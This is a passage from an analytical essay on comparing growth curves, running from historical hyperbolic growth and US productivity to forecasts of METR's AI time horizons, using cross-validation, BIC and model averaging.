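Garfinkel and Roodman also disagreed about the early data. Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. When Roodman lowered or raised all the output estimates together, B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the median explosion year stayed between 2043 and 2050.

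That check doesn't cover errors at a single date, which can matter more. The next table changes only the population in year 1 and keeps Roodman's figures of 4 million for 10,000 BCE and 438 million for 1500.

| Population in year 1 | Annual growth, 10,000 BCE–1 CE | Annual growth, 1–1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 112 million (a third lower) | 0.033% | 0.091% |
| 168 million (Roodman's figure) | 0.037% | 0.064% |
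| 252 million (50% higher) | 0.041% | 0.037% |

If the true figure was 50% higher, growth did not accelerate between the two periods. The uncertainty range for that year in HYDE, the climate-modelling database, is ±75%. So the data cannot show whether growth was already accelerating before 1500, and therefore cannot distinguish a long hyperbolic trend from a single late transition.

Replying to Garfinkel's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the estimates for this period might be too noisy to use. But he argued that discarding them should make people more uncertain, not more confident that growth came in jumps. Discarding them removes one piece of evidence for smooth acceleration, but also one of the main pieces against it, since growth in that period was slower than a hyperbola predicts.

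Garfinkel also examined archaeological data and judged that the best-grounded series were weakly in tension with hyperbolic growth. Many of these series use radiocarbon dates as a proxy for population. Christiano objected that the series show bursts of growth at different times in different places, so each needs its own break date, and that two unrelated curves joined at a chosen date will fit almost any data. Christiano also doubted that radiocarbon dates can track population when people are changing how they live and what they leave behind. These objections weaken the case for jumps without supporting the hyperbola.

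### Do extra parameters count against the jumps?

Christiano thought that smooth acceleration should have the higher prior probability. Three exponentials have many more parameters than Roodman's model, so they should fit much better even if they are wrong. Growth changing in two jumps also did not seem simpler to him than growth rising continuously with noise.

Another commenter found the point about parameters only mildly compelling, arguing that experience with similar systems should easily provide enough evidence to outweigh a difference in complexity. Christiano clarified that the objection was to any particular set of three exponentials. Even if jumps and smooth acceleration are equally likely beforehand, the probability given to jumps must be spread across many possible dates and growth rates, so each specific history starts with a very low probability.

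This is correct, but the Bayes factor already includes that penalty. Someone who also lowers the prior odds of jumps because jumps need more parameters counts the penalty twice, so a lower prior needs some other justification.

The size of the penalty also depends on how the model is written. Hanson's versions have eight curve parameters, but one participant in the debate sketched a model of distinct phases with only five free parameters. Roodman's model has four, just one fewer, so simplicity is a weak reason to prefer it over the five-parameter model.

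The evidence from similar systems is mixed. The commenter thought most industries grow in fast S-curves that level off. Christiano cited semiconductors, batteries and farming, where productivity has improved fairly continuously for decades. Both could be right, since many small S-curves can add up to either a smooth trend or a few large steps.

The jump to farming has a clearer mechanism. Christiano suggested treating total food as the food people find plus the food they grow. If farmed food increases faster, total growth speeds up when farmed food becomes the larger part, as in a sum of exponentials. For the Industrial Revolution, Garfinkel listed many differences between farming and industrial economies, such as energy sources, education and organised research. Christiano replied that if many separate factors drive growth, they should produce gradual change unless something made them all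 shift together. Garfinkel answered that historians generally believe they did shift together, and often describe one as causing another.

Hanson's fits partly support Christiano. A plain sum of three exponentials describes the transition to industry badly, and the version that describes it well spreads the transition over more than four centuries. A jump that slow is hard to tell apart from a smooth acceleration, even with good data.

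### The slowdown since the 1960s

Growth in world output has clearly accelerated, from about 0.04% a year between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE to 3.4% a year between 1973 and 2019. A tenfold error in the output estimate for 10,000 BCE would change the earlier rate by only 0.02 percentage points. A single exponential cannot describe both periods, but the data are too poor to distinguish a hyperbola with large shocks from a few exponential modes with slow transitions.

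Neither model predicted the slowdown in population growth since the 1960s or in output growth since the early 1970s. Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* reports that output per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, and concludes that nobody can be sure whether this one is different.

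In Kremer's theory, higher output supports more people, who produce more ideas, which raise output further. But birth rates have fallen as incomes have risen, which breaks the first link, so the theory that best explains past hyperbolic growth gives no reason to expect it to continue. Roodman and Coefficient Giving both suggest that advanced AI could restart the acceleration by adding to the supply of ideas. That may be right, but the case for it has to rest on evidence about AI, since nothing comparable has happened in the past 12,000 years.

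## Testing curves on later data

R², AIC and BIC all score a curve on the same data used to fit it, and the penalties in AIC and BIC correct for this only under assumptions that historical series often violate. A more direct test is to score the curve on data not used to fit it. Waiting for new data can take decades, as it did for the 1960 population curve, so analysts usually hold back part of the existing record, fit each curve to the rest, and measure its prediction error on the part held back.

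### Filling gaps is easier than forecasting

A common way to hold data back is k-fold cross-validation (k here is the number of groups, not of parameters). The analyst randomly assigns the observations to k groups, fits the curve to all but one group, scores it on the group left out, and repeats until each group has been left out once. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each observation is its own group.

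*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) points out that a randomly chosen point in a time series usually has neighbours on both sides, so predicting it means filling in a missing value. Serial correlation makes this even easier. In hourly solar power data, the example used in *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026), the weather changes little from one hour to the next, so after a random split the model trains on hours almost identical to those it is tested on. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, warn that leave-one-out scores overstate how well a model forecasts, because later observations help to predict earlier ones.

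Predicting values between observations also does little to show that a parameter is unnecessary. Suppose growth is exponential, and an analyst fits two curves to 24 evenly spaced observations with independent errors of variance σ². The table gives the expected squared prediction error in units of σ².

| Task | Exponential | Quadratic in logs |
|---|---|---|
| Predict one left-out observation | 1.09 | 1.15 |
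| Forecast half a record ahead | 1.52 | 7.32 |

The useless t² term raises the squared error by about 5% for filling a gap, but makes it nearly five times as large for forecasting ahead by half the record's length.

However, *lassopack* (2019) cites a proof that k-fold cross-validation remains valid for purely autoregressive models, which predict each value from earlier values alone, if the errors are uncorrelated. The proof does not cover a curve fitted to calendar dates, but it might cover a regression of growth on the previous level.

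### The expanding window

Expanding-window validation tests only forecasts.

1. Choose the candidate curves, the minimum window, the forecast horizon and the error measure before looking at any results.
2. Fit every curve to the observations in the minimum window, which begins at the start of the record.
3. Forecast the observations that fall within the horizon, and record the errors.
4. Add the next observation to the window and refit every curve, including any break date.
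5. Repeat until no later observations remain, then average each curve's errors.

Testing from many starting points reduces the risk that chance decides the comparison. Svetunkov (2025) notes in *Rolling Origin* that with a single test period, an outlier or a shift in level can make a poor model look better than a good one. Some forecasters instead use a sliding window, which drops the oldest observation whenever it adds a new one. This suits a series whose distant past is irrelevant, but the window stays too short to measure a slight acceleration well.

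If the minimum training window is short, the first forecasts come from flexible curves fitted to barely more points than they have parameters, and a few very large errors can dominate the average. A longer window leaves fewer tests. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, a 2026 study of ship data, dealt with this by leaving the earliest periods out of the evaluation and keeping the same ratio of training to test data throughout.

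The test horizon should match that of the forecast the analyst wants to make. Rival growth curves nearly coincide one step ahead. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) describes a one-step forecast as closer to interpolation than a two-step one. Longer horizons separate the curves but allow fewer tests.

The usual error measure is the root mean square error, the square root of the average squared miss. It uses only the central forecast. The log predictive score is the log of the probability density the model assigned to the value that occurred, so it also penalizes a forecast for giving too narrow or too wide a range.

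The method's main weakness is that the test periods are few and overlap. Two ten-year forecasts made a year apart share nine of their ten years. A record of 73 years allows about 60 such forecasts but at most seven that do not overlap. An analyst who tries many curves and keeps the one with the lowest held-out error also begins to fit the test data. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* therefore recommends using the final test period only once.

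### US productivity since 1947

Economists have used forecasts of this kind to study US productivity, where the alternative to exponential growth is slower growth. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that measured labour and capital do not explain, and economists often treat it as an indicator of technology. Growth theory usually assumes that TFP grows exponentially, but Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, argues that it grows linearly, by a constant amount each year. This is the case B = −1 in the equation that makes the growth rate proportional to y^B.

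US TFP, set to 1 in 1947, has risen by about 0.025 a year. Its growth rate was therefore 2.5% at first, 1.25% after 40 years, when TFP had doubled, and 1% after 60 years. A straight line predicts this slowdown, which puzzles economists who expect exponential growth.

To test the two models, Philippon updated an estimate of the trend each year, giving 5% weight to the latest change and 95% to the previous estimate. Philippon then projected TFP from its latest level, adding a constant amount each year for the linear model and a constant percentage for the exponential one. The two models therefore had the same flexibility. The next table gives the root mean square errors as a share of average TFP.

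| Period | Horizon | Linear | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–2019 | 10 years | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| 1947–2019 | 20 years | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| 1890–2019 | 10 years | 8.6% | 10.7% |
| 1890–2019 | 20 years | 14.5% | 20.9% |

Doubling the weight on the latest change did not alter the ranking, nor did measuring the postwar errors in logs.

With so few separate test periods, the linear model might have been more accurate by luck. Philippon checked this by simulating 5,000 histories of exponential growth, each 73 years long, with the average and volatility of the postwar data. Linear forecasts were more accurate in about a quarter of them, but by more than 1.5 percentage points, roughly the actual lead at ten years, in only 2%. Among histories in which growth happened to slow, 4% had a lead that large.

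### The break around 1930

A single straight line does not fit the longer record. A test for structural breaks in the annual increments from 1890 to 2019 finds one, in 1933. With TFP set to 1 in 1890, the estimated increment rises from about 0.02 a year before the 1930s to about 0.07 by 1950. Philippon attributes the change to the spread of electricity and the internal combustion engine. Neither model could have predicted it, and both models' forecasts for the 1950s were too low. Using British output per person as a rough substitute for TFP, Philippon dates earlier breaks to about 1650 and 1830.

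Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, compare the models by their log predictive scores. In each model the trend drifts at random, and there are two parameters to estimate, the size of the shocks to TFP and the size of the shocks to its trend. For each year up to 2022, they calculated the density that each model, ten years earlier, would have given to the actual level of TFP. The linear model's lead, Δ, is the difference between the two models' summed log scores. They convert it into a probability with

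posterior odds = prior odds × exp(γΔ)

If exp(Δ) were a true Bayes factor, setting γ = 1 would give the ordinary Bayesian formula. Jones and colleagues set γ to 0.25 because neither model is exactly right and the ordinary formula is too sensitive to noise. They think noisy data can easily produce a lead of 3, which would multiply the odds by 20 with γ = 1 but by only 2.1 with γ = 0.25.

The linear model had a prior probability of only 0.1. Its posterior probability stayed near 0.1 until about the 1970s, then rose. Apart from a short dip in the 2000s, it has been close to 1 since, including in 2022. Data up to 1960 could not distinguish the two models because growth before the First World War was too slow for their curves to separate, and the break in the 1930s made a series of straight lines look like a curve that bends upward.

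The overlap between forecasts weakens this result somewhat. Summing the scores of ten-year forecasts made every year counts each year's shock about ten times. A γ of 0.1 would roughly correct for this, but then even a lead of 30, the top of the chart's scale, would raise a prior of 0.1 only to 0.69. However, the posterior also approached 1 with five-year forecasts, for which a γ of 0.25 is close to the right correction, so overlap probably doesn't fully explain the result.

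The pattern is not confined to the US. In data for 23 countries since 1950, linear forecasts had smaller ten-year errors in all but one. (The exception is Greece in the paper's table of errors and Ireland in its text.)

### Objections to linear growth

The linear model may fit better because of how it describes the shocks rather than the trend. US productivity growth has become less volatile since the 1950s. If shocks have a constant absolute size, as in the linear model, their percentage size falls as TFP rises. *Report likelihood ratios*, a 2022 post on LessWrong, found the data since 1954 about 50 times as likely under linear growth as under exponential growth. When both models had an extra parameter for changing volatility, the ratio fell to 1.56, which would raise a prior probability of 50% to only 61%.

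Jones and colleagues later let the volatility change three times in each model, and the linear model's posterior probability still approached 1. Part of the disagreement comes from the forecast horizon, since the LessWrong post scored predictions one year ahead. With growth starting at 2% a year, linear and exponential forecasts differ by 0.02% after one year and by about 2% after ten. In Philippon's own Bayesian comparison, the evidence outweighed any prior at every horizon except one year.

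Another problem is that a line with breaks has many more parameters than a single exponential. A commenter on Jason Crawford's post *Is growth linear not exponential* simulated 133 years of exponential growth with random shocks and found that a two-piece line consistently fitted better than the true model. *Report likelihood ratios* fitted both models with three breaks to the British series, which goes back to the 1200s. The exponential version came out 3,742 times as likely, although the author suspected that the fitting program had missed the best solution.

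In reply, Jones and colleagues allowed each model two breaks in US data since 1890, then repeated the test with only one break for the linear model. The linear model's posterior probability approached 1 both times. This answers the objection for the US data but not for the older British data.

Crawford finds it plausible that the breaks mark major technologies such as railways and electrification, but objects that the model doesn't specify how often breaks occur or how large they are. Philippon suggested that the chance of a break might be roughly 0.5% to 1% per year. At those rates, a 30-year forecast has a 14% to 26% chance of including at least one break of unknown size. Growth has been faster than exponential over the long run, so breaks would have to become larger or more frequent, which a constant annual chance does not produce. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Jones and colleagues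 call US productivity growth "conditionally additive", which leaves room for such breaks.

In Marginal Revolution's *Additive Growth* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen doubted that TFP was the right quantity to study. He pointed out that GDP in advanced economies had looked exponential until recently, and suggested that TFP might be a "meaning-poor residual". For example, if innovation is increasingly built into new equipment, statisticians may record it as investment. Philippon's model allows output per hour to curve upward while TFP follows a straight line, because capital accumulates as TFP rises. The evidence for linear growth therefore applies to TFP and not directly to GDP.

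### Have AI capabilities accelerated?

Epoch AI used an expanding window in its April 2026 study of AI progress. It tested four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models get five attempts to submit working code and have no external tools

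For each measure, Epoch fitted eight curves by least squares. These included a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and other models, and quadratic, exponential and hyperbolic curves.

Epoch prepared the data in four ways because the choice of AI models can create or hide an acceleration. The first version kept only models that beat every earlier release. The second kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third recorded the best available score on each day, and the fourth interpolated daily between record-setting models, so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress.

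The first training window for METR's time horizon ended in January 2024, and those for the other measures ended between June 2024 and January 2025. Each window gave every curve at least four or five points to fit. Epoch then forecast all later data, added one observation to the window and repeated the process. It calculated errors for the next point and for forecasts 3, 6, 9 and 12 months ahead. It had decided beforehand to treat the six-month forecast as the main one.

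On the first three measures, Epoch found strong evidence that progress had sped up, and the pair of separate lines forecast best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. Epoch suggests that recent training has not focused on such restricted conditions, but WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break.

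To test how stable the rankings were, Epoch removed one observation at a time (or, for the daily series, one block of 10% of the data) and compared the curves again. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials counted as one of the best. With 20 or fewer observations, a curve can qualify by beating the winner in a single trial, so the check is lenient, and Epoch describes it as approximate. For each individual measure, several other faster-than-linear curves also performed well, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. The growth rate strongly affects forecasts. If a trend that doubles every seven months became twice as fast, the time horizon would grow about 116-fold in two years. If the trend became three times as fast, the time horizon would grow about 1,250-fold.

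The tests also cover only a short time. Even METR's series, which starts earliest, has room for only about four separate six-month periods, and all the measures were tracking the same event, the arrival of reasoning models. The winning pair of lines also benefits from hindsight, because no forecaster in January 2024 could have fitted a line to reasoning models before companies had released any. The study is therefore better evidence that progress sped up than that this pair of lines will forecast the next few years well. Epoch adds that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, and that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

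BIC plays a small role in the procedure. One of the eight curves is a line that may bend once, and Epoch uses BIC to decide whether it should. Epoch then ranks that curve against the other seven by held-out error.

### When BIC and held-out error disagree

BIC is closely related to held-out error. It approximates a model's average likelihood, and Fong and Holmes (2019) proved in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* that the log of this average equals a cross-validation score averaged over every possible test set of every size. Some of those test sets contain almost the entire record, so the model must predict them from little more than its prior, which helps explain why Bayes factors depend so heavily on the prior. Fong and Holmes suggest scoring predictions only after an initial training phase, which is similar to setting a minimum window.

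*A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) explains that the average likelihood is a product of one-step-ahead predictions. Longer forecasts would therefore add no evidence if one of the models were exactly right. They are useful because every model is wrong somewhere, and an error too small to notice over one year can accumulate over ten. For US productivity, one-year predictions hardly separate the models once they allow volatility to change, while ten-year forecasts clearly favour the linear model. Someone who needs a ten-year forecast should give more weight to the ten-year result.

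Held-out error can also unfairly penalise a flexible curve. Suppose growth is accelerating, and in a quadratic fitted to 24 observations the true t² coefficient is two standard errors from zero. At that value, BIC narrowly favours including the term. But curvature is very hard to measure in a short record, and with only the first 12 observations the same coefficient is about a third of a standard error from zero. Including the term makes forecasts worse on average until the window holds 19 observations, so an expanding window that starts at 12 would usually rank the exponential first. That ranking reflects how well each curve would have forecast from shorter records, but the forecaster now has all 24 observations. Listing the errors by window, instead of only averaging them, can show whether the flexible curve improves as data accumulate.

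A curve with a strong BIC result can still fail on held-out data if it has overfitted a few unusual points. The discontinuity for Google DeepMind's models in Epoch's 2024 study may be an example of such overfitting.

The measures also differ in how they treat the end of the record. Lange, Pütz and Kopp (2016), in *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?*, compared linear and exponential growth in GDP per person in 18 rich countries from 1960 to 2013. They decided against holding back the last few years, because the financial crisis would have dominated the test, and used AIC, AICc and BIC on the whole series instead. AIC favoured linear growth in 11 of the 18 countries. (They considered only growth rates of zero or more for the annual increments, so the 11 may include countries where the increments were shrinking.)

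Criteria computed on the whole series have a further advantage when a real change occurs near the end of a record. BIC can detect a large break from a handful of observations after it. Held-out error can favor a curve that includes the break only if some of those observations are in the training window and others are left to test the forecast.

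## What to conclude when several curves fit equally well

Analysts have fitted exponentials, hyperbolas and sigmoids to METR's time horizons, which rate AI models by the length of task they complete half the time. From much the same data, they have concluded that progress will continue at a steady pace, that AI would overtake METR's human testers at every task length in 2026, and that progress passed its fastest point in mid-2025.

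### Four curves for one record

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 forum post, compares four curves on the same results. METR first estimates each AI model's horizon from its successes and failures, then fits a line to the logarithms of the horizons. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the first step doesn't use release dates, so the exponential trend is an empirical finding rather than an assumption.

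The reanalysis combines the two stages using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty. Here the AI models are the students and METR's tasks are the questions. A task's difficulty is a linear function of the log of the time people need to complete it, plus a random term because tasks of the same length are not equally hard. Ability follows a curve over time, and if it rises in a straight line, the horizon grows exponentially.

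The table gives the average forecast date for two horizons, with 95% credible intervals. The 125-year horizon is a threshold that some forecasters associate with automated coding.

| Ability curve | Curve parameters | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | 3 | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027–Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028–Mar 2032) |
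| Power law | 3 | Jan 2028 (May 2027–Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028–Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | 4 | Almost never | Almost never |

The post compares the curves by a leave-one-out predictive score. For each result, it fits the curve to all the other results and takes the log of the probability that the curve gives to the one left out. The score is the sum of these logs. Higher is better, and the four curves' scores differed by at most about 6 points.

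The author's conclusion that the data cannot separate the curves is reasonable, despite the six-point difference in score. That difference would mean odds of 400 to 1 if it were the log of a Bayes factor, but the score adds up thousands of task results from only a small number of AI models. All the results from one AI model share a release date, so they provide little more information about the trend than a single precise measurement of that model would. Each result is also scored with the same model's other results still in the fit, so the score does not test forecasting.

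The author also tried a curve with a singularity. After fitting, the probability distribution for the singularity's date was almost the same as the prior. The data therefore contained almost no information about the date, and a date taken from such a fit mostly reflects the analyst's prior.

A METR researcher replied that the post had used only recent AI models, and that the linear curve and a power law bending slightly upwards would probably fit best with data back to 2019. The author refitted all four curves to the full record, and the largest difference shrank to about 3 points. None of the smooth curves fit the bend around 2024 well.

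The forecast also depends on what counts as success. If the target is an 80% success rate instead of 50%, the linear curve reaches 125 years in December 2032 for a task of average difficulty for its length. The date moves to August 2034 for a task drawn at random from those of that length, because the hardest tasks pull the average success rate down. The author acknowledges that all these intervals are too narrow, because the analysis treats the human times as exactly known.

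### A hyperbola relative to people

Another analyst did find a winner, after changing the measure. Instead of asking when an AI model succeeds half the time, the analyst compared its success rate with that of METR's human testers. For a task that takes people d minutes, both success rates follow METR's success curve, rewritten as

success rate = 1/(1 + exp[−(α + β·log₂ d)])

where α sets the success rate on very short tasks and β, which is negative, sets how fast it falls as tasks get longer. With αₕ and βₕ for the human testers, the two curves cross at

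H = 2^[(αₕ − α)/(β − βₕ)]

The crossing point H is the human-relative horizon. For GPT-5 it was 269 minutes, compared with 137 minutes on METR's measure. The human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, and AICc favoured a hyperbola for it but an exponential for METR's own horizon.

The hyperbola has three curve parameters and the exponential has two. The analyst left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, partly because METR had tested them differently, which would leave about 13 leading models. With 13 observations, the extra parameter adds 4.3 points to the AICc penalty, and the hyperbola must reduce the RSS by 28% to offset this. One or two unusual models can easily produce a reduction that large, and the analyst found that the result depended heavily on which models were included.

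The choice of measure is a bigger problem. H becomes infinite when β equals βₕ, which only requires the AI model's success rate to fall with task length as slowly as the testers' did. Claude Opus 4.5 almost reached that point, with a β of −0.40 against the testers' −0.38, and its calculated horizon was 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. METR considers its testers poorly motivated, and if they had completed 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of the fitted 22%, the same model's horizon would have been 36 minutes.

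The hyperbola may not be the right formula. If β approaches βₕ at a constant rate, the exponent in the equation for H is proportional to 1/(T − t), so log H follows a hyperbola and H grows faster than a hyperbola. The singularity date is then when two fitted slopes match, and it is not evidence of the kind of feedback that produces hyperbolic growth.

### A sigmoid that has already turned

Ge and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, placing the steepest point of their sigmoid in June 2025. Three curve parameters are not too many for 15 AI models, but every sigmoid has a steepest point, so finding one does not show that growth has slowed. METR replies that the left side of a sigmoid looks like an exponential, so as long as growth shows no sign of slowing, small changes in the data can change the estimated ceiling enormously.

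The errors Ge and colleagues published for the sigmoid and METR's exponential come from fits on different scales, so the BIC difference calculated from them is meaningless. That difference is 35 points in favour of the sigmoid, or odds of about 40 million to one.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a richer model, in which the horizon is the product of two parts:

horizon = γ₁·base·(1 + γ₂·reasoning)

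The reasoning part applies only to reasoning models. When both parts are sigmoids, the formula has six curve parameters. The base ability curve is steepest in November 2024 and the reasoning curve in June 2026, more than six months after the last observation. Only six or seven of the 15 AI models were reasoning models, so the data hardly constrain the June 2026 date.

Ge and colleagues preferred sigmoids partly because a version with exponential parts had a mean squared error of 2,875, compared with 204 for the sigmoids. The exponential version includes METR's curve as a limiting case (γ₂ = 0), so it could have matched that curve's error of 340. Its error was eight times as large because they had fitted it to successes and failures on individual tasks, not to the horizons, so the errors can't be used to rank the curves. They acknowledge that their model assumes a plateau unless there is another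 breakthrough.

### Which forecasts have survived

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using a set of tasks that includes much longer ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

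These results and earlier ones from 2026 rule out several forecasts. The table counts a work week as 40 hours, and its first two rows start from Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours in November 2025.

| Curve | Forecast | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every 7 months | 16 hours by November 2026 | About 40 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 4.3 months | 35 hours by November 2026 | About 40 hours |
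| Ge and colleagues' single sigmoid | Ceiling below about 5 hours | About 12 hours in February 2026 |
| Superexponential curve from the *AI 2027* scenario, for 80% success | 4 hours at the end of 2025 | A little over 1 hour in February 2026 |
| 2025 hyperbola fitted in hours | Singularity between November 2025 and November 2026 | About 40 hours in November 2026 |

The sigmoid's ceiling is less than twice GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, because GPT-5 came out after the curve's steepest point, when it was already more than halfway up. The 12-hour figure is METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports it with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and even the low end is above the ceiling. The *AI 2027* comparison comes from a comment on tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, which already called GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes strong evidence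 against that curve.

The record favours an exponential that became steeper around 2024 over a steady seven-month doubling or an early plateau, but it does not rule out a gentler superexponential curve. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimates doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. That sequence could come from smooth acceleration or from one change in growth rate plus noise. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's January 2026 update, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months. The post forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but says progress could also speed up as AI helps with research. The November figure of 3.6 months does not clearly support either view, although a strongly hyperbolic trend should have shortened the doubling time by then.

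The same ambiguity affects the evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's model scores and found that a jump followed by a line 1.63 times as steep matched the points quite well. METR had argued only against a jump with no change in slope.

### Better measurements or more of them

More AI models will help separate the curves only if METR can measure long horizons accurately. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. By June, METR (2026) could not find an upper limit for Claude Mythos 5 using 38 of its hardest software tasks, though it judged the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. At that precision, both an exponential and a mild superexponential curve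 would count as on-trend.

Analysis choices also matter more near the limit of what the tasks can measure. METR found that reasonable alternatives to its success curve changed its estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out public tasks cut the estimate from about 12 hours to 7. These choices affect recent models most, so they can bend the end of a trend.

The overall pace of growth is more certain than the shape of the curve. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but raising every horizon by the same percentage doesn't change the doubling time. The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. The times for those tasks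 would then be too short compared with the rest, and growth would have been faster than it looks.

A well-measured trend on METR's tasks may not describe other work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own figures, and OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. METR (2026) warns that reasonable ways of extending its tasks to months or years could give quite different trends.

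### Averaging over the curves

An analyst who cannot choose a curve can average their forecasts, giving more weight to the better ones. Let Δ be a curve's BIC minus the lowest BIC among the candidates. If the curves were equally probable beforehand, the weight on curve i is

wᵢ = exp(−Δᵢ/2) / Σ exp(−Δⱼ/2)

where the sum runs over all the curves. Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1.

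The next table applies this to the invented example, with observations ten years apart and the hyperbola's singularity 500 years after the last observation. Growth after the jump is assumed to be 1% a year.

| | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Two exponentials with a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ | 0 | 0.65 | 4.18 |
| exp(−Δ/2) | 1.000 | 0.723 | 0.124 |
| Weight | 54% | 39% | 7% |
| Growth over the next 100 years | 3.7-fold | 5.9-fold | 2.7-fold |
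| Growth over the next 600 years | 2,500-fold | Infinite | 400-fold |

The average forecast for 100 years is

0.54 × 3.7 + 0.39 × 5.9 + 0.07 × 2.7 = 4.5-fold

The average for 600 years is infinite, and would be even if the hyperbola had a weight of one in a million, so it doesn't measure how plausible a singularity is. If the singularity date is uncertain, any chance of a singularity within 100 years makes the average for 100 years infinite too.

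Medians and other quantiles avoid this. Sorted by size, the forecasts for 600 years put 7% of the probability on 400-fold growth, 54% on 2,500-fold and 39% on infinity. The median is therefore 2,500-fold, and every quantile above the 61st percentile is infinite. A reader learns more from the median and the 39% probability than from either curve alone. (If the hyperbola's weight were above 50%, the median would be infinite as well, and the analyst should report lower quantiles and the probability of a singularity by each date.)

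Averaging dates can fail when one of the curves may never reach the target. In the METR reanalysis, a 50–50 mix of the quadratic and the power law gives a mean date of about March 2030 for the 125-year horizon. Adding the saturating curve makes the mean date infinite, because that curve almost never reaches 125 years. With equal weights on all four curves, the median is still finite, at roughly the end of 2031.

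Any mistake in the BIC values carries over to the BIC weights. In the invented example, the weight on the pair with a jump falls from 7% to 0.3% if the break date is counted as three parameters. The weights also cover only the curves on the analyst's list. If all of those curves omit some limit on growth, their average will omit it too.

### Bringing in theory openly

Equal prior probabilities are a choice too. An analyst with a theory can replace them by multiplying each term by that curve's prior probability:

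wᵢ = priorᵢ·exp(−Δᵢ/2) / Σ priorⱼ·exp(−Δⱼ/2)

Suppose one analyst believes that growth feeds on itself and gives the hyperbola a prior probability of 60%. Another expects resource limits to prevent this and gives it 10%.

| | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Two exponentials with a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst's prior | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| First analyst's weights | 40% | 58% | 2% |
| Second analyst's prior | 80% | 10% | 10% |
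| Second analyst's weights | 90% | 8% | 1% |

The BIC difference of 0.65 is so small that the data have hardly changed either analyst's view of the hyperbola. Both analysts should say so, and argue about feedback and resource limits instead of the third decimal place of R². In Epoch AI's 2024 data on frontier training compute, by contrast, the curve with a kink beat the simple exponential by 38 BIC points. Someone who began with odds of a million to one against the kink would end up favouring it by more than 100 to 1.

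Priors also stop an analyst from changing the answer by adding similar curves. Suppose the analyst adds a quadratic in logs with the same BIC as the hyperbola. With equal priors on all four curves, the exponential's weight falls from 54% to 39%, although the data have not changed. Splitting the hyperbola's prior probability between the hyperbola and the quadratic keeps the exponential at 54%.

For METR's horizons, the relevant theories concern what drives AI progress. Superexponential growth is more likely if AI models speed up AI research. A slowdown is more likely if the cost of computing power grows or the gains from reasoning end. An analyst can turn these arguments into prior probabilities before fitting, and show how the forecast changes under someone else's priors. An analyst who chooses a curve because it matches a theory, then cites its close fit as support for the theory, is counting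 the same belief twice.

### What a sound comparison reports

A reader needs enough detail to redo the comparison and to see which choices affect the forecast.

- All the curves tried, including those the analyst abandoned early, with their formulas and the reasons for considering them.
- The number of observations, n, and the parameter count, k, for each curve, with the count used for any break date. For METR's trend, n should be close to the number of AI models, not the number of task attempts.
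- The scale of the errors, in levels or logs, and confirmation that every curve's score refers to the same observations on that scale. If the analyst excluded any observations, the results with them restored.
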